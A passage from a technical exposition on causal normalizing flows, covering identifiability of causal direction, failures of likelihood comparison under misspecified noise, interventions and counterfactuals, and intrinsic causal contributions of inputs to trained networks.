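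The affine form is deliberately restrictive, because a flow that can fit any distribution can fit it in any order of the variables. Given the earlier variables, an affine flow can only shift and stretch its base distribution. Khemakhem and colleagues illustrate this with two independent variables that follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. An affine flow with a Gaussian base cannot reproduce them, because $e^{-x_2}$ would have to equal a quadratic function of $x_2$ everywhere.

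### When the direction is identifiable

The main theorem assumes that two variables follow the affine equation with independent noise, and that the function $t$ from cause to effect is nonlinear and invertible. The causal direction is then identifiable if both noise variables are Gaussian. For additive models, Khemakhem and colleagues cite an earlier result and state that the direction is identifiable under any noise distribution. This claim is slightly too strong, since Immer and colleagues point to a known list of exceptions.

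A more detailed version of the theorem gives the exceptions for Gaussian noise. Let $y=f(x)+v(x)\,n$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian and independent of $x$, $f$ and $v$ are twice differentiable, and $v>0$. Suppose a model of the same kind, $x=g(y)+w(y)\,m$, fits in reverse. The two log-densities must then be equal. Differentiating them twice in $x$ and twice in $y$ removes every term except

$$\left(\frac{1}{v^2}\right)''(x)=\left(\frac{1}{w^2}\right)''(y).$$

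The left side depends only on $x$ and the right side only on $y$, so both are constant, and $1/v^2$ and $1/w^2$ are polynomials of degree at most two. Working through the remaining terms leaves two possibilities:

- $f$ and $g$ are linear, $v$ and $w$ are constant, and both variables are Gaussian. Models A and B are this case.
- $v^2=1/Q$ and $f=P/Q$, where $Q$ is a positive quadratic and $P$ has degree at most two. The reverse model has the same form, and both variables have densities from a special non-Gaussian family. (The theorem itself prints $v=1/Q$, but its proof gives $v^2=1/Q$.)

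In the second case, $f$ approaches the same value at both ends of the line, so it cannot be invertible. An example is $X_2:=U_2/\sqrt{1+X_1^2}$, where $X_1$ has a density proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}/\sqrt{1+x_1^2}$. The joint density is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\big(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^2\big)\Big),$$

which stays the same when the variables swap places.

Khemakhem and colleagues expected identifiability to hold for other noise distributions too. Immer and colleagues later proved that it does, except in what they call pathological cases, when the densities are smooth and the variables have no upper or lower limits. A reversible model has to satisfy a different differential equation for each value of the cause, and a single density rarely solves them all. Nobody has a complete list of the exceptions. For bounded variables, *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive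 heteroscedastic errors* (2026) finds that much milder conditions are enough. Some condition is still necessary, as the uniform example shows. Its reverse model has kinks at $X_2=\pm1$, so requiring smooth functions rules it out, but a neural network can approximate a kink arbitrarily closely.

### Comparing the likelihoods

To find the direction in practice, Khemakhem and colleagues train one flow in each order and compare their mean log-likelihoods on data held out from training:

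$$R=\mathbb E[\log L_{1\to2}]-\mathbb E[\log L_{2\to1}].$$

A positive $R$ means that $x_1$ is the cause, and a negative $R$ means that $x_2$ is. In the running example the two orders tie, so the sign of $R$ in any one sample is due to chance.

With more variables, one can compare all possible orderings, but ten variables already have over 3.6 million. The alternative is to run the PC algorithm first and use $R$ only to orient the links it leaves undirected.

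Once the causal order is determined, the fitted flow can be used to compute interventions and counterfactuals like any other SCM. The noise is drawn from the base distribution for an intervention and computed from the instance as $u_j=\exp(-s_j)(x_j-t_j)$ for a counterfactual. Suppose the fitted mechanism is $X_2:=2X_1+2^{X_1}U_2$ and the instance is $(1,4)$. Then $u_2=(4-2)/2=1$. Had $X_1$ been 0, $X_2$ would have been $0+1\cdot1=1$, and the adding network would have output 1. An additive model with the same mean would keep the full residual of 2 and give an output of 2.

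### Simulations, cause–effect pairs and brain data

Khemakhem and colleagues simulated linear, additive, noise-stretching and more strongly nonlinear mechanisms, with 25 to 500 cases per dataset and 250 repetitions. The noise and the flow's base both followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Only the flow found the right direction consistently across all mechanisms. Its accuracy stayed the same when they switched the noise to a Gaussian or Student's t distribution but kept the Laplace base. This was a mild test, because all three distributions are symmetric, have one peak and extend without limit.

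On 108 real pairs with known causal directions, an extended version of the collection that Mooij and colleagues used, the flow got 73% right. Two methods based on additive noise got 69% each, about four pairs fewer than the flow, and a linear likelihood method got 66%.

Khemakhem and colleagues also tested the flow on recordings from 118 electrodes on one person's scalp. They randomly reversed some of the recordings in time, and the task was to tell which ran forwards. The flow did about as well as the other methods on the recordings where each method was most confident, and better on the rest.

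They tested predictions of interventions using brain scans of 16 epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in or near the cingulate gyrus. They trained the flow on scans at rest, then predicted activity in an auditory region while a current stimulated the cingulate gyrus. The median absolute error was 0.586, compared with 0.643 for a linear model and 0.655 for an additive one, with standard deviations of about 0.05. Evidence from real interventions is rare in this field, but the improvement is small, and the researchers supplied the causal direction themselves.

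### When the noise has the wrong shape

The uniform example shows how a flow can favor the wrong causal direction. If affine flows with a Gaussian base are fitted in both orders with unlimited data, each flow's mean log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by the sum of the dependence between the two recovered noise variables and each variable's mismatch with the base. In the true direction, the dependence is 0, but both noise variables are uniform instead of Gaussian, so the shortfall is about 0.35. In the reverse direction, the dependence is also 0 because the stretching removes it. This flow treats $X_2$ as the source, and $X_2$ is closer to Gaussian than either of the two independent terms that make it up, so the shortfall is only about 0.21. The flow with the wrong direction therefore has the higher mean log-likelihood, by 0.14 per case.

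More data only make the wrong answer more certain. With a uniform base distribution, the correct direction would score about 0.16 higher per case, so the assumed shape of the noise determines which direction is chosen.

Sun and Schulte (2023), in *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models*, found the same failure in experiments. They generated datasets of 10,000 cases from a nonlinear location-scale model and fitted flows with a Gaussian base. With Gaussian noise, comparing likelihoods always gave the right causal direction. With uniform noise, it gave the right direction for 60% to 70% of datasets when the noise was weak or moderate, and for 10% when it was strong.

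They trace the worst failures to cases in which, after standardization, predicting the effect from the cause leaves more variance unexplained than predicting the cause from the effect. About 40% of the real cause–effect pairs have this property. So does the uniform example, where the mean conditional variance is 0.2 for the effect given the cause and 0.19 for the cause given the effect.

Across 336 settings with other kinds of misspecified noise, the likelihood comparison did worse than guessing in 289 and got every dataset wrong in 110. Accuracy often fell as the sample size grew.

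Sun and Schulte propose keeping the fitted flows but choosing the direction in which the residual is more nearly independent of the supposed cause. If the flow estimates the mean and spread of the effect correctly, the residual in the true direction is the real noise up to a shift and a scale, whatever the base distribution. This method did worse than guessing in only 6 of the 336 settings, and on 99 real pairs it raised the weighted accuracy from 73% to 82%. But it needs more data than the likelihood comparison, which did better in 49 of 84 settings with correctly specified noise and 500 cases. The residual can also be independent of the supposed cause in both directions, as it is with a location-scale model in the uniform example.

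Skewed noise causes a similar problem. In *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models*, Klippert and Marx (2025) tested the flow of Khemakhem and colleagues on location-scale data with three levels of skewness, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 71% to 66%. On the real pairs and a standard set of simulations, it reached at most 44%, compared with the 73% that both earlier studies reported for the real pairs. Klippert and Marx used default settings, so the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on tuning.

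Their own method allows the noise to be skewed. Its likelihood version made no errors on the skewed data but averaged 77% over 13 established benchmarks, while a version that tests independence averaged 85%. They also extended the likelihood version to graphs of six and ten variables, where it directed 97% and 99% of the links correctly when given the true set of equivalent graphs. When the PC algorithm had to estimate that set, the mean number of errors in the six-variable graphs rose from 0.14 to 2.27. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors* likewise warns that likelihood methods become inconsistent when the noise model is wrong, so they can fail even with unlimited data.

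### Rescaled and mismeasured data

Changing a variable's units should not affect the recovered causal direction. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) shows that dividing each variable in an additive noise model by its standard deviation gives another additive noise model with the same arrows but rescaled mechanisms and noise. For an affine flow, rescaling changes the log-likelihood by the same amount in both orders, so $R$ stays the same if training succeeds equally well. Sun and Schulte found that the failure under a wrong noise assumption occurs both with and without standardization.

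Scale does affect how far reported accuracies can be trusted. In many simulated datasets, variance grows along the causal order because each variable adds noise to what it inherits. A method can then score well just by treating the variable with the smaller variance as the cause. In the running example, this rule would favour model A. After standardization, the effect in both models is 0.894 times the cause plus noise of variance 0.2. Both variables then have variance 1, so the rule cannot choose between the models.

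Immer and colleagues standardize their data first for this reason, but standardization does not remove every artefact of simulation. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) finds that regression coefficients tend to increase along the causal order even in standardized data. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) adds that standardization can break assumptions about the size of the noise, such as the equal variances that Peters and Bühlmann require.

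No choice of units can correct for measurement error. Zhang gives an example in which the recorded cause is the true cause plus random error. The effect's residual is independent of the true cause but not of the recorded one, so the test can reject the right direction.

### Reversed attributions

In the uniform example, the adding network's output is $3U_1+U_2$, and $X_1$ contributes 90% of its variance. The Gaussian flow with the higher likelihood has the arrow from $X_2$ to $X_1$. Its order-based ICC gives $X_1$ about 2% and $X_2$ about 98%, nearly the same reversal as between models A and B. The data could not determine the direction in that case, but here they come from a linear model whose direction is identifiable, and the flow still credits the wrong input.

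The attribution shares add up to 100% in either direction, so the error can't be detected from them. The risk also grows with the number of inputs. Sun and Schulte reached 82% accuracy on real pairs. If each arrow has that chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that five arrows are all right is about 37%.

Immer and colleagues note that one can decline to choose a causal direction if the residuals pass the independence test in both directions. An analyst who declines in the uniform example would report both attributions, and would need to know how the inputs arise to decide between them.

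## Causal normalizing flows, which recover the noise variables from a known order

Affine flows restrict the mechanisms so that an analyst can infer the causal order from the data. An analyst who already knows the order does not need this restriction. In the uniform example, someone who knows that $X_1$ comes before $X_2$ can let the mechanism of $X_2$ take almost any form and still recover its noise from the data. Counterfactuals and the Shapley ICC require this noise. Javaloy and colleagues work out when it can be recovered and call the resulting model a causal normalizing flow.

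### Why the mechanisms must be monotone

They assume the following:

- Every mechanism is smooth and invertible. Given a variable's direct causes, each of its values comes from exactly one noise value, and the mechanism and its inverse are both differentiable.
- The causal graph has no cycles.
- There are no hidden common causes, so the noise variables are independent.
- The analyst knows a causal order. Knowing the whole graph helps but is not necessary.

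If we hold the direct causes fixed, a smoothly invertible mechanism must either rise everywhere or fall everywhere as the noise increases. The mechanism is then a continuous function of the noise that never takes the same value twice, and a continuous function that rises and then falls would take some values twice.

A mechanism also cannot rise with its noise for some values of the causes and fall for others, as long as the causes vary continuously. The difference $f(\mathrm{pa},1)-f(\mathrm{pa},0)$ is positive where the mechanism rises and negative where it falls, and it changes continuously with the causes. To change sign it would have to be 0 somewhere, but then the noise values 0 and 1 would give the same result. Each mechanism is therefore monotone in its noise, in the same direction for all values of the causes. If it falls, we can replace $U$ with $-U$ to make it rise.

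This excludes the version of model A in which the sign of $U_2$ flips with $X_1$. In that version, the difference is $s(X_1)$, which jumps from $-1$ to 1 without passing through 0.

### SCMs as triangular maps

A map from $(u_1,\dots,u_d)$ to $(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ is triangular monotonic increasing (TMI) if $x_k$ depends only on $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and rises strictly with $u_k$. To write model A in this form, we substitute the first equation into the second:

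$$x_1=u_1,\qquad x_2=2u_1+u_2 .$$

The inverse of a TMI map is also a TMI map, here $u_1=x_1$ and $u_2=x_2-2x_1$, and so is the composition of two TMI maps.

Javaloy and colleagues show that one can rewrite any SCM without cycles as a TMI map with independent noise. After the substitution, one goes through the variables in causal order and replaces each mechanism with a conditional quantile function, which returns the value that has a given rank among cases with the same direct causes. For model A it gives

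$$X_2=2X_1+\Phi^{-1}(Q_2),$$

where $Q_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rank into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian. At the instance $(1,3)$, $X_2$ is higher than in 84% of cases with $X_1=1$, so $Q_2=0.84$. Had $X_1$ been 0, the value with the same rank would have been 1, which agrees with the counterfactual computed from the original equations.

The rewriting always preserves the distribution of the data, but it preserves counterfactuals only if the original mechanisms were monotone. It gives the version with the flipping sign the same quantile function as model A, so it loses the flip.

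An autoregressive flow is a TMI map too, if all its layers use the same variable order. Each layer applies an increasing function to each variable, and the function's shape depends on the earlier variables. With flexible enough functions, a single layer can approximate any TMI map. The flow and the SCM therefore belong to the same class. The remaining question is how much two models in this class can differ if they fit the same data.

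### The identifiability theorem

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) show in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that if two TMI maps with independent noise produce the same data distribution, each noise variable of one model is an invertible function of the corresponding noise variable of the other. They assume that the noise has a positive density everywhere.

The proof for two variables is short. Let $f$ turn the noise $U$ into data in the first model, and let $g$ do the same with the noise $V$ in the second. The map $h=g^{-1}\circ f$ takes noise values from the first model, computes the data point they produce, and finds the noise values that the second model assigns to that point. It is a composition of TMI maps, so

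$$h(u_1,u_2)=\big(h_1(u_1),\;h_2(u_1,u_2)\big),$$

where $h_1$ rises with $u_1$ and $h_2$ rises with $u_2$. Both models produce the same data, so $h(U)$ has the same distribution as $V$. We have to show that $h_2$ does not depend on $u_1$.

Fix $U_1$ at some value $u_1$. This does not change the distribution of $U_2$, because $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent. It fixes the first noise variable of the second model at $h_1(u_1)$, but leaves the second one with its usual distribution, because $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent too. So $h_2(u_1,U_2)$ has the distribution of $V_2$ whatever the value of $u_1$. Since $h_2$ rises with its second argument,

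$$P(U_2\le t)=P\big(h_2(u_1,U_2)\le h_2(u_1,t)\big)=F_{V_2}\big(h_2(u_1,t)\big),$$

where $F_{V_2}(v)$ is the probability that $V_2$ is at most $v$. Writing $F_{U_2}$ for the same function of $U_2$ and solving for $h_2$ gives

$$h_2(u_1,t)=F_{V_2}^{-1}\big(F_{U_2}(t)\big).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $u_1$, so $h_2$ only relabels the values of $U_2$. With more variables, the same argument applies to each variable after fixing the noise of all earlier variables.

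The remaining ambiguity affects some uses of the model but not others. Xi and Bloem-Reddy imagine two research groups that fit equivalent models to the same data, and call a task identifiable if both groups must get the same result. Computing the effect of raising the noise of $X_2$ by 1 is not identifiable, because the result depends on the unit in which a model expresses the noise. The relabelling, like a change in the scale of the noise, affects neither counterfactuals nor the Shapley ICC. For data from model A, a perfectly fitted flow with the right order therefore attributes 90% of the output variance to $X_1$ and 10% to $X_2$.

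If both groups also choose the same distribution for the flow's noise, such as a standard Gaussian, they recover identical noise values. They then measure the noise in the same unit, but they still do not know its true unit.

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend the argument to all counterfactuals. They give conditions under which any two triangular monotonic SCMs agree on every causal question, including questions about several hypothetical changes at once, even if their noise variables differ. They argue that this result provides a theoretical guarantee for several earlier models, whose designers aimed only to identify individual counterfactual outcomes.

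### Why the data cannot supply the order

The theorem compares two models with the same variable order. Javaloy and colleagues point out that the same quantile method can produce an equivalent SCM for any other order. A fully flexible flow therefore fits the data equally well in every order and recovers independent noise each time.

In the running example, the noise of model B, rescaled to variance 1, is

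$$v_1=\frac{2u_1+u_2}{\sqrt5},\qquad v_2=\frac{u_1-2u_2}{\sqrt5},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the noise values of model A, $v_1$ belongs to $X_2$ and $v_2$ to $X_1$. The second pair is the first pair rotated and reflected. Independent Gaussian variables of equal variance stay independent under this operation, so nothing in the data indicates which pair is real. A flow with the wrong order mixes the two sources of variation that an attribution should separate.

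Linear models already have this ambiguity for Gaussian data, but a flexible flow also has it for data from which a more restricted model could identify the direction. In the uniform example, the affine flow had different likelihoods in the two orders. A flexible flow has the same likelihood in both, because in the reverse order it can use the conditional rank of $X_1$ as the noise of $X_1$.

For the instance $(0.5, 1)$, the adding network outputs 1.5. If $X_2$ had been 0, the true model would have left $X_1$ at 0.5, and the output would have been 0.5. In the reversed model, 0.5 is the median of $X_1$ among cases with $X_2=1$, so setting $X_2$ to 0 moves $X_1$ to the median among cases with $X_2=0$, which is 0, and the output is 0. Both flows have the same likelihood, so the analyst has to get the order from domain knowledge, experiments, or a separate method that restricts the mechanisms.

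### What the order leaves for training to find

An order allows an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one, and usually some of these arrows are missing. Javaloy and colleagues use a chain of three variables as an example:

$$x_1=u_1,\qquad x_2=2x_1+u_2,\qquad x_3=3x_2+u_3 .$$

Solving the last equation for the noise gives $u_3=x_3-3x_2$, which does not contain $x_1$ because no arrow runs from $X_1$ to $X_3$. They prove that any flow that recovers the noise up to relabelling must have the same zeros as the true model, a property they call causal consistency. So a perfectly trained flow with the right order also recovers the graph. The XOR example cannot arise here because, when mechanisms are monotone, an arrow that matters for counterfactuals also changes the conditional distribution of its effect.

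In practice the sample is finite and training is imperfect, so a flow that knows only the order may keep small spurious dependencies. If the graph is known, one can remove the forbidden connections from the network, which is called masking. How well this works depends on the direction in which the network computes and on its number of layers:

| Design | Causal knowledge | Right zeros from noise to data | Right zeros from data to noise |
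|---|---|---|---|
| Noise to data | Order | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Noise to data, masked | Graph | Guaranteed with enough layers | Not guaranteed |
| Data to noise | Order | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Data to noise, masked, several layers | Graph | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Data to noise, masked, one layer | Graph | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

A network that computes data from noise needs at least as many layers as there are arrows in the longest causal path, because the mask lets the effect of a noise variable move only one arrow per layer. In the chain, $x_3=6u_1+3u_2+u_3$, so the effect of $u_1$ must move along two arrows to reach $x_3$, and the network needs at least two layers.

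In a network that computes noise from data, extra layers can introduce dependencies that the graph forbids. The first layer may use $x_1$ to transform $x_2$ into an intermediate value $z_2$. If the second layer then uses $z_2$ to compute $u_3$, $u_3$ depends on $x_1$ even though every layer obeys the mask. This cannot happen with a single layer. When the graph is known but neither the mask nor the number of layers guarantees consistency, Javaloy and colleagues add a penalty on the forbidden partial derivatives. The penalty helps but slows training considerably.

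The direction also affects speed. Training requires computing the noise for each observed data point. A data-to-noise network does this in one pass, while a noise-to-data network has to be inverted one variable at a time. For generating new data, the noise-to-data network is faster because it is the one that needs only a single pass.

### Interventions without changing the mechanisms

A flow that computes all variables from the noise at once has no separate equation for $X_i$, which makes it awkward to replace the mechanism of $X_i$ with a constant. To compute $do(X_i=\alpha)$, Javaloy and colleagues leave the flow unchanged and alter the noise.

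In model A, the instance $(1,3)$ has noise $(1,1)$. To apply the intervention $do(X_2=1)$, we replace the observed $x_2=3$ with 1 and invert the flow at $(1,1)$, which gives $u_2=1-2\cdot1=-1$. We keep the original $u_1=1$ and run the flow forwards, which gives $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2\cdot1-1=1$. This result is a counterfactual because we started from an observed instance. If we start from randomly drawn noise instead, the same procedure gives a sample from the interventional distribution.

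The new noise value must depend on the causes of the intervened variable, because it has to cancel their influence. The published code of Khemakhem and colleagues instead computed the noise value with all other variables set to 0, which for $do(X_2=1)$ gives $u_2=1$. In an instance with $x_1=1$, this makes $X_2$ equal to 3 instead of 1. The shortcut works only for variables without causes. Their paper also describes a slower step-by-step method that works in general.

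Intervening by changing the noise works only if $X_i$ could naturally take the value $\alpha$ given its causes, since otherwise no noise value produces it. The method therefore cannot represent an intervention that forces a variable outside its natural range, although an ordinary SCM can.

### Tests on simulated data

To compare the designs, Javaloy and colleagues simulated a linear chain of four variables and trained each design five times. Masked noise-to-data networks failed when they had fewer layers than the chain's three links. Data-to-noise networks generally gave more accurate distributions, average effects and counterfactuals, and masking by the graph clearly improved the accuracy of the average effects. The masked data-to-noise network with a single layer did best on every measure, so the team used it in all later tests.

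They then compared it with the flow of Khemakhem and colleagues, equipped with the corrected intervention method, and with VACA, an autoencoder that builds the causal graph into a graph neural network. Both flows used affine layers. The table gives the typical error of the counterfactuals, averaged over five runs, for four of the twelve simulated models:

| Simulated model | Causal normalizing flow | Flow of Khemakhem and colleagues | VACA |
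|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 3 variables, all connected | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.19 |
| Nonlinear, 4 variables, Simpson's paradox | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Nonlinear, 9 variables in two chains | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Linear, 3 variables, all connected | 0.21 | 0.14 | 7.22 |

In Simpson's paradox, the relation between two variables changes when one accounts for a third, so a model that misses part of the structure can badly misestimate an effect.

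The two flows fitted the observational data about equally well in these four cases, so the differences in their counterfactuals most likely arise because the causal normalizing flow received the graph and the other flow did not. When all variables are connected, the graph contains no more information than the order, and the causal normalizing flow had a slightly smaller error in one such case and a larger error in another. In the sparse nine-variable model, its error was one eighth of the other flow's.

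VACA's problem comes partly from how it intervenes. It cuts the connections into the intervened variable in every layer, but the network's intermediate values need not correspond to the variables of the SCM. Javaloy and colleagues construct a case in which VACA represents the true model exactly but predicts the wrong effect after the cut.

Further tests varied the assumed noise distribution and the type of layer. Replacing a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution made the fit to the data worse but hardly changed the effects and counterfactuals. The order here is fixed in advance, so a wrong noise shape cannot reverse the causal direction, as it can in affine flows that search for that direction. Layers built from splines, which can bend the noise as well as shift and stretch it, beat affine layers on all measures. The theorem assumes a flow that can match the data exactly, which affine layers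 often cannot do.

### Discrete variables and incomplete graphs

A discrete variable does not fit the theory directly, because many noise values must produce the same observed value. Javaloy and colleagues treat the discrete variable as the whole-number part of a hidden continuous variable. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to each observed value, train the flow on the result, and round down to get the discrete value back.

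The theorem then applies to the continuous version of the data, which includes artificial noise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider identifiability highly unlikely for discrete data with continuous noise. Adding noise makes the flow usable, but it also selects one of the mechanisms that fit the data. In the XOR example, $Y$ remains independent of $X$ after the noise is added, so a well-trained flow returns the coin model and gives $X$ an intrinsic contribution of 0, even if the data came from encryption.

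If the causal relations within a group of variables are unknown, Javaloy and colleagues treat the group as a block. They choose an arbitrary order inside it and allow arrows between two blocks wherever any of their members might be connected. The flow then recovers the noise of each block as a whole, but it may mix the noise variables inside the block. One can intervene on an entire block and compute its joint contribution, but not divide that contribution among its members. In the running example with an unknown arrow, the single block gets 100% of the output variance, which is correct but uninformative. Blocks become informative when there are several and their order is known.

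They used both techniques on the German Credit dataset, in which the task is to predict whether an applicant is a good credit risk. Its seven discrete features formed four blocks with known causal relations. The aim was a counterfactually fair classifier, which on average gives the same prediction whether an applicant's sex is set to male or female and the consequences for the other features are worked out. They trained two kinds of classifier on different inputs and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found:

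| Inputs to the classifier | F1, logistic regression | F1, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 72.3 | 76.0 |
| All features except sex | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Only features that sex does not influence | 59.7 | 68.3 |
| Noise variables, except that of sex | 73.1 | 77.4 |

Dropping every feature that sex influences loses a lot of information. The noise variables keep the part of each feature that does not come from sex, so the classifiers that used them did as well as those that used every feature. The differences among the best classifiers are smaller than the spread between runs.

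The measured unfairness of the classifiers trained on noise variables was exactly 0, compared with 2.78 for the support vector machine that merely left out sex. A value of 0 was almost inevitable, because a counterfactual calculation changes the noise of sex and holds all other noise variables fixed, and these classifiers use only the variables held fixed. The same flow produced the counterfactuals for the audit, so if it had recovered the wrong noise, the audit would still have given 0 and the classifier could be unfair in reality.

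### Later designs

Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024) object in *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow* that restricting the flow to one layer limits what it can learn. They illustrate the problem with adding a layer using a simplified admissions system in which gender and age affect a test score, and only the score affects the decision. In an ordinary flow with a middle layer, gender can influence the decision through the intermediate value of the score, even when the score itself stays the same.

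They solve this by processing the variables in stages. The first stage produces the variables without causes, the next produces those whose causes are complete, and so on. Each stage leaves all other variables unchanged. In the admissions system, the score is final before the model starts computing the decision, so no intermediate value can carry additional information about gender. Each stage can contain as many layers as needed.

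In their tests, this flow had no forbidden dependencies, while a causal normalizing flow with several layers had some. On a nonlinear three-variable model, this flow's counterfactual error was 0.14, compared with 0.79 for the single-layer flow. It was more accurate in most comparisons, but it needs the complete graph, and training and evaluation took about 130% longer on average. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Javaloy and colleagues reported an error of only 0.13 for their flow on a model of the same kind, and spline layers can restore some of the lost flexibility.

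*Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering* (Le, Do and Tran, 2025) presents a method that needs only the order of the variables and avoids building monotone functions into the network. Each variable moves continuously from its noise value at time 0 to its data value at time 1. A neural network computes the variable's velocity from its current position, the time and the values of the variables earlier in the order.

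The resulting map is monotone because paths with the same values for the earlier variables cannot cross. If one path started above another and ended below it, the two would have to meet at some moment. But they follow the same velocity rule, so by a standard theorem on differential equations, only one path can pass through that point at that moment. A higher noise value therefore always leads to a higher data value. The theorem only requires that the velocity be continuous in time and not change infinitely fast with position, and ordinary networks with finite weights meet both conditions.

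Le and colleagues train the network by drawing a random noise value for each data value, picking a random point on the straight line between them, and having the network predict the line's direction. A faster version estimates all variables in parallel, and its running time stayed nearly constant as the number of variables grew from 5 to 50.

Their results also show that a model can fit the data well and still give inaccurate counterfactuals. In a simulated model with four variables in a diamond shape, a causal normalizing flow with spline layers matched the observational data almost as closely as the new method did, and the interventional data slightly better. Its mean squared error on counterfactuals was 0.16, compared with 0.0004 for the new method. The theorem guarantees the right counterfactuals when the fit is exact, but it does not limit how large their error can be when the fit is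 slightly off.

Other flows were more accurate than the new method in some tests. The spline flow was closer to the observational and interventional distributions in one three-variable model, and an affine flow had the lowest counterfactual error in one of the larger models. On the brain-stimulation data that Khemakhem and colleagues used, the new method's median error was 0.583, against about 0.60 for the other flows and for a linear model, but this difference was well within the spread between runs.

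### Independent noise is not evidence of a correct model

Javaloy and colleagues warn that hidden common causes, cycles, a wrong order or mechanisms that are not invertible can invalidate the results. They add that maximum likelihood training does not test whether the recovered noise variables are independent. A poorly trained flow may leave some dependence between them, which makes the calculation of interventions wrong because it draws each noise variable separately.

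After training, an analyst can test whether the recovered noise variables are independent. This test detects a bad fit but not a hidden cause or a wrong order, because the flow constructs independent noise for any distribution that it can fit. For example, neither input causes the other in model C, but a flow trained on its data in the order $X_1$, $X_2$ still computes $u_1=x_1$ and $u_2=x_2-2x_1$, which are independent.

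Javaloy and colleagues recommend checking the model against experimental data before relying on it. In the running example, setting $X_1$ to 1 would raise the mean of $X_2$ to 2 if model A is true and leave it at 0 under B and C. Setting $X_2$ to 1 would then distinguish B from C, because the mean of $X_1$ would rise to 0.4 under B and stay at 0 under C. These experiments could not confirm that the mechanism of $X_2$ is monotone, because the version of model A with the flipping sign predicts the same results.

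## Intrinsic contributions computed with a flow for three trained networks

A causal normalizing flow recovers the noise variables given a known causal order, and the Shapley ICC measures how much of a network's output depends on each of them. Saha and colleagues combine the two. They fit a flow to the inputs of a trained network, draw noise values, and pass each draw through the flow and then through the unchanged network.

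Earlier calculations of ICC used simpler mechanisms. Janzing and colleagues assumed additive noise for the car data and set every coefficient to 1 for the river data. A flow can represent any smooth mechanism that increases with its noise, so the analyst no longer has to choose a narrower form.

### Why every matching flow gives the same contribution

Saha and colleagues call the ICC of an input identifiable if, for a given network, it can be computed uniquely from any positive joint distribution of the inputs and the output. Pearl's definition compares all models that satisfy a stated set of assumptions, while this one leaves the assumptions to be listed separately. They are a graph without cycles, no hidden common causes, and smooth, invertible mechanisms. "Positive" can only apply to the distribution of the inputs, because the inputs determine the network's output and most combinations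 of inputs and output therefore never occur.

They measure the share of the output's variance that the known noise explains:

$$\phi(\hat Y\mid U_I)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid U_I]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)},$$

where $I$ is the set of inputs whose noise is known. The ICC of $X_j$ given $I$ is the increase in $\phi$ when $U_j$ joins the set. The explained and the remaining share of the variance add up to 1, so this is the same quantity as the earlier reduction in remaining variance, divided by the total. In model A, the mean output given $U_1$ is $3U_1$, which has variance 9, so $\phi$ is $9/10$. It is $1/10$ for $U_2$ and 1 for both. Learning another noise variable never lowers $\phi$, so no contribution is negative.

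Their main theorem states that two causal normalizing flows that both match the distribution of the data give every input the same ICC. The proof starts from the result that Javaloy and colleagues use, by which each noise variable $V_j$ of one flow is an invertible function $h_j(U_j)$ of the corresponding noise variable of the other. Matching noise values produce the same inputs, and therefore the same output. Anyone who knows $U_I$ can compute $V_I$, and the reverse, so both contain the same information about the output:

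$$\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid V_I]=\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid U_I].$$

The two sides are equal in every case, so they have the same variance. This holds for every set $I$, and both the Shapley and the order-based ICC are averages of differences between such variances.

Suppose a second flow for model A uses $V_1=U_1^3$ as the noise of $X_1$. A case with $U_1=2$ then has $V_1=8$. The mean output is 6 whether we condition on $U_1=2$ or on $V_1=8$. The two flows give the noise different values, but the contribution of $X_1$ is 90% under both.

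The theorem holds only if both flows use the same causal order, but its printed statement does not mention the order. A flow with the order $X_2$, $X_1$ also matches the data of the running example exactly, but attributes 2% to $X_1$ and 98% to $X_2$. The order-based ICC also requires the causal order, but it does not require a flow.

The theorem does not support the claim by Saha and colleagues that an input gets a Shapley ICC of 0 if setting it never changes the output's distribution. The XOR example contradicts the claim, but its binary variables violate the theorem's assumptions. The following counterexample satisfies them. Let $X_1$ and $U_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, let $X_2:=X_1+U_2$, and let the network output $\sin(2\pi x_2)$. Setting $X_1$ only shifts the starting point of a full wave, so the output's distribution stays the same, and once $X_2$ is set, the value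 of $X_1$ is irrelevant. But neither noise variable explains any of the variance alone, and together they explain all of it, so each input has a Shapley ICC of $1/2$. The error in the published proof is the inference that the output does not depend on the input's noise if it has the same *possible* values with and without the intervention.

### Sobol indices

Engineers ask a similar question about simulation models: how much of the variation in the result comes from each uncertain input? Sobol indices are a standard answer when the inputs are independent. They split the function $f$ into a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on. The part for a set $T$ is what the inputs in $T$ contribute jointly, beyond the parts of all smaller sets:

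$$f_T(x_T)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid x_T]-\sum_{T'\subsetneq T}f_{T'}(x_{T'}),\qquad S_T=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_T)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The parts are uncorrelated, so the indices $S_T$ add up to 1.

If a network outputs $x_1+2x_2+x_1x_2$ and its inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the terms $x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ have variances 1, 4 and 1. The indices are therefore $1/6$ for the first input alone, $4/6$ for the second alone and $1/6$ for the pair.

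Saha and colleagues prove that for independent inputs

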